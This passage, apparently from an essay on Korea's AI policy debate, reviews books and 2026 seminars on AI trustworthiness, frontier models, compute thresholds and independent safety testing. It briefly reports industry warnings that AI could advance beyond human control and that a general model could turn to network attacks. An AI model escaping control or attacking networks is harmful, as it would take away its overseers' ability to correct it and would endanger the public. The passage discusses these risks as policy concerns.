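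The 2025 sequel has chapters on safety inspections, open models that cannot be withdrawn after release, and the shift from AI "safety" to "security". None of its chapter titles mentions fairness, explainability or privacy. According to one passage, Anthropic released Claude 4 with stricter safeguards because of the risk of biological and other weapons, and there will be more calls for governments or international organisations, rather than companies, to manage how people use such models. That would go beyond five properties a developer can build into a product. However, the passage does not identify its speaker, and the publisher promotes the book by citing Ha's position as the president's senior secretary for AI, so the view may well be Ha's rather than Han's.

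### From trustworthiness to frontier models

By 2026 the Korean debate had moved on to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and whether anyone could control them. Books had begun to discuss these topics earlier. *The Age of AGI* (2024), for instance, devotes its middle third to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and then covers safety policy.

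On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies warned publicly that AI could advance beyond human control. Korea's National AI Strategy Committee responded with a seminar on 1 October about slowing development, which Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported for iNews24 in *안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수* ("Safe Frontier AI Capability Is a Necessity, Not a Choice"). Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the Korean AI company Upstage, argued that if Korea slowed down, its gap with the large foreign companies would become permanent. He wanted Korea to first obtain AI that can improve itself, and then consider safeguards and a slower pace in line with other countries.

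Kim has a commercial interest in this, but he is right that a country behind the frontier would do little to reduce the world's risk by stopping alone. His order of events is harder to defend, because if self-improving AI is what makes people fear losing control, Korea would be taking that risk before it had the safeguards. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence made the more modest proposal that Korea should be able to test and control models independently while working with other countries.

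Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, thought that the legal categories of "high-impact" uses and compute thresholds could not adequately cover models whose abilities are broad and hard to predict. The Act's list of fields works for hiring software, but a general model can move from writing letters to attacking computer networks without anyone selling it for that purpose. A compute threshold measures only the computation used in training, so it can miss a smaller model that gains ability from better data or from more computing time when it answers.

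Ha, by then the committee's standing vice-chair, said Korea needed safe frontier capability to become one of the world's top three AI powers. He had already argued in *AI war* that Korea must build its own competitive large-scale AI ecosystem to keep its people's data from coming under foreign control.

That ambition has a safety rationale as well as an economic one. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'* ("AI Safety, Too, Is a Closed League") for ZDNet Korea that the companies with the best models had previously concentrated on finding new risks but were now starting to set the evaluation methods and safety standards. A country without such models, or without people able to test them, would have to rely on the developers' claims about safety.

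Participants in a newspaper roundtable that October argued that Korea could use safety and trust to distinguish its AI in world markets, according to Jung Hyun-jung (2026) in *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야* ("Korea Must Seize 'Moral Leadership' in AI"). This would work only if foreign buyers could tell a safer product from one that was merely advertised as safe, which again requires credible testing.

Kim Myung-joo, head of Korea's AI Safety Institute, was more concerned with the public. In Kim Dong-won's November interview with him, *AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* ("AI Risks Are Only Beginning, and Even People Who Don't Use It Become Victims"), Kim Myung-joo said that a state that had announced a transition to an AI society must give citizens somewhere to take their new worries.
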